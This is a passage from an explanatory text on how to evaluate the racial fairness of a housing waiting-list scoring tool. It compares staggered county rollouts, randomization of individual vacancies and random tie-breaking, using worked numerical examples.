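The Colorado design would not work well on a single housing waiting list. If staff ranked half of the clients by a new score and half by an old one, all of them would compete for the same places. The comparison would count both one client's gain and another's loss, which could make the tool's effect look up to twice as large as it is.

A *staggered rollout* avoids this by randomizing whole waiting lists. Suppose 12 counties plan to adopt a new tool within a year, and a lottery decides which three switch each quarter. In the first quarter, the analyst compares the racial gap in enrollment in the three counties that have switched with the gap in the other nine. If the gap averages −1 point in the three and −4 points in the nine, the estimated effect is +3 points. Every county gets the tool within the year, and no client competes with someone on another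 county's list.

The random order also justifies a permutation test, which can compare the observed difference with the differences calculated for all 220 ways to choose three counties out of 12. The design's main weakness is that it has only 12 independent units. It also can't measure effects that take years to appear, because no unscored group remains once the last county has switched.

A single county could randomize vacancies instead. It would rank everyone with both tools and flip a coin each time a place opened to choose which ranking to use. The analyst would then compare the share of Black clients among those who enrolled through each ranking. If 200 vacancies were filled from each ranking, and Black clients took 40% of the places under the old tool and 50% under the new one, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. This design would require staff to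 keep conducting the old 45-minute interview. The two rankings would also affect each other slightly, because a client who gets a place through one leaves both.

*Random tie-breaking* is easier for an agency, because it already has to choose among clients with the same score. Suppose 300 clients have a score of 10 and there are 100 places. A lottery gives each of them the same chance of an offer, whatever their race. If 80% of white winners and 65% of Black winners then enroll, that gap must have arisen after the draw, for example because staff could not reach people or referrals failed.

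This lottery would provide information that the housing study lacks, because chance alone would decide who goes without an offer. If Black and white people who lost the lottery with the same score later had different rates of hospital stays or deaths, that would be evidence that the score corresponds to different levels of risk for the two groups. The lottery can't show whether the new tool is fairer than the old one, since winners and losers have the same new score.
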